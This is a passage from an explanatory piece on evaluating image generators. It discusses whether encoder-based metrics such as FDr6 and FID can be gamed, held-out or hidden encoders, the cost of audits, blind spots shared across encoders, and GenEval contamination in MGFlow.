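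Blind human comparison doesn't depend on an encoder. Yang and colleagues ran one because some one-step generators had overtaken the many-step RAE on FDr6, and they wanted to know whether they had "merely found a broader but still hackable automatic metric". They placed the two grids in random order and counted a tie as half a vote for each side. If their 2,929 votes were spread evenly over the six comparisons, each comparison received about 490, for a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a 60% preference but not a 52% one. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only seventeen voters.

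A further safeguard would be to score submissions with an undisclosed encoder, much as machine-learning competitions use hidden test sets. The image studies discussed here all grade with encoders that anyone can download and train on. Secrecy would protect less over time, because developers could learn something about the encoder from each published score. Even if a developer knows nothing about the encoder, the best of 20 equally good submissions will score about $1.87\sigma$ too well on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score's random errors. The organizer would therefore have to limit submissions and replace the encoder from time to time. AdvFD, the method of Gao and colleagues, changes its encoder continually, but it uses that encoder in the training loss, so the encoder can't also serve as a held-out check.

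### Cost, common blind spots and new targets

Checking a gain with extra encoders takes little compute. A pass through the large version of DINOv2 takes 162 billion operations per image, according to *Align the Pair, Not the Sample*, so 50,000 images take about $8 \times 10^{15}$. Training the paper's small baseline generator took $1.24 \times 10^{20}$, more than 15,000 times as many. The audit can reuse the images generated for FID. Extra encoders add much more computation when they are part of the loss, since they then run at every training step and take up memory, as Gao and colleagues point out. Human studies are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for gains that have passed the automatic checks.

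A more serious objection is that all the graders may miss the same fault. Yang and colleagues believe that some flaws in generated images escape every encoder they tested. In *HistoFID*, a shift in hue scored between 0.01 and 0.11 on the sensitivity scale for all six encoders. The scale is relative, so these scores don't prove that the encoders ignore hue, but a seventh similar encoder probably wouldn't help.

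Some blind spots come from the procedure and not from what the encoders learned. Yang and colleagues resize images to 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and to 224 by 224 for MAE and SigLIP2. A 512 by 512 image therefore loses about two thirds of its pixels before it reaches Inception-v3 and four fifths before it reaches the other two. This resizing can remove faults in the finest detail. FDr6 would also miss differences between the distributions of generated and real images if their moments matched under all six encoders.

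*HistoFID* demonstrates a blind spot built into the usual distance, which pools the images from all slides. It assembled two collections of slides from the same kinds of tissue image. Each slide contained a single kind of tissue in one collection and an equal mix of two kinds in the other. The usual distance between the collections stayed at its floor. With CHIEF, a network that computes one vector for a whole slide, the distance was about 320 times as large. A second whole-slide network showed no difference, possibly because it is designed to use each image's position on the slide. A better encoder for single images would not have helped, since the collections differed only in how the images were grouped.

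The last objection is that any published check will become the next training target, which is already happening. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced FDr6 and, in the same paper, trained generators on three of its encoders. A version of AMFD for text-to-image generation later trained on ten encoders at once. It did no better than a version with three (0.845 against 0.846) on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes. Using ten also left fewer well-known encoders to serve as independent graders.

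A grader can still help improve images after it becomes a training target. Training on three encoders produced gains that people noticed, and it may be hard to match many different encoders without drawing the right thing. But a score is much weaker evidence once it is part of the loss, so a developer who adds an encoder to training has to find another to check the gain.

Reference data can also compromise a benchmark. MGFlow turned FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image generator, into a one-step generator and raised its GenEval score from 0.794 to 0.900. The training reference images included images from GenEval, so the benchmark was not fully held out. AMFD is a fairer comparison for MGFlow because it followed the same protocol. AMFD's best GenEval score was 0.846.
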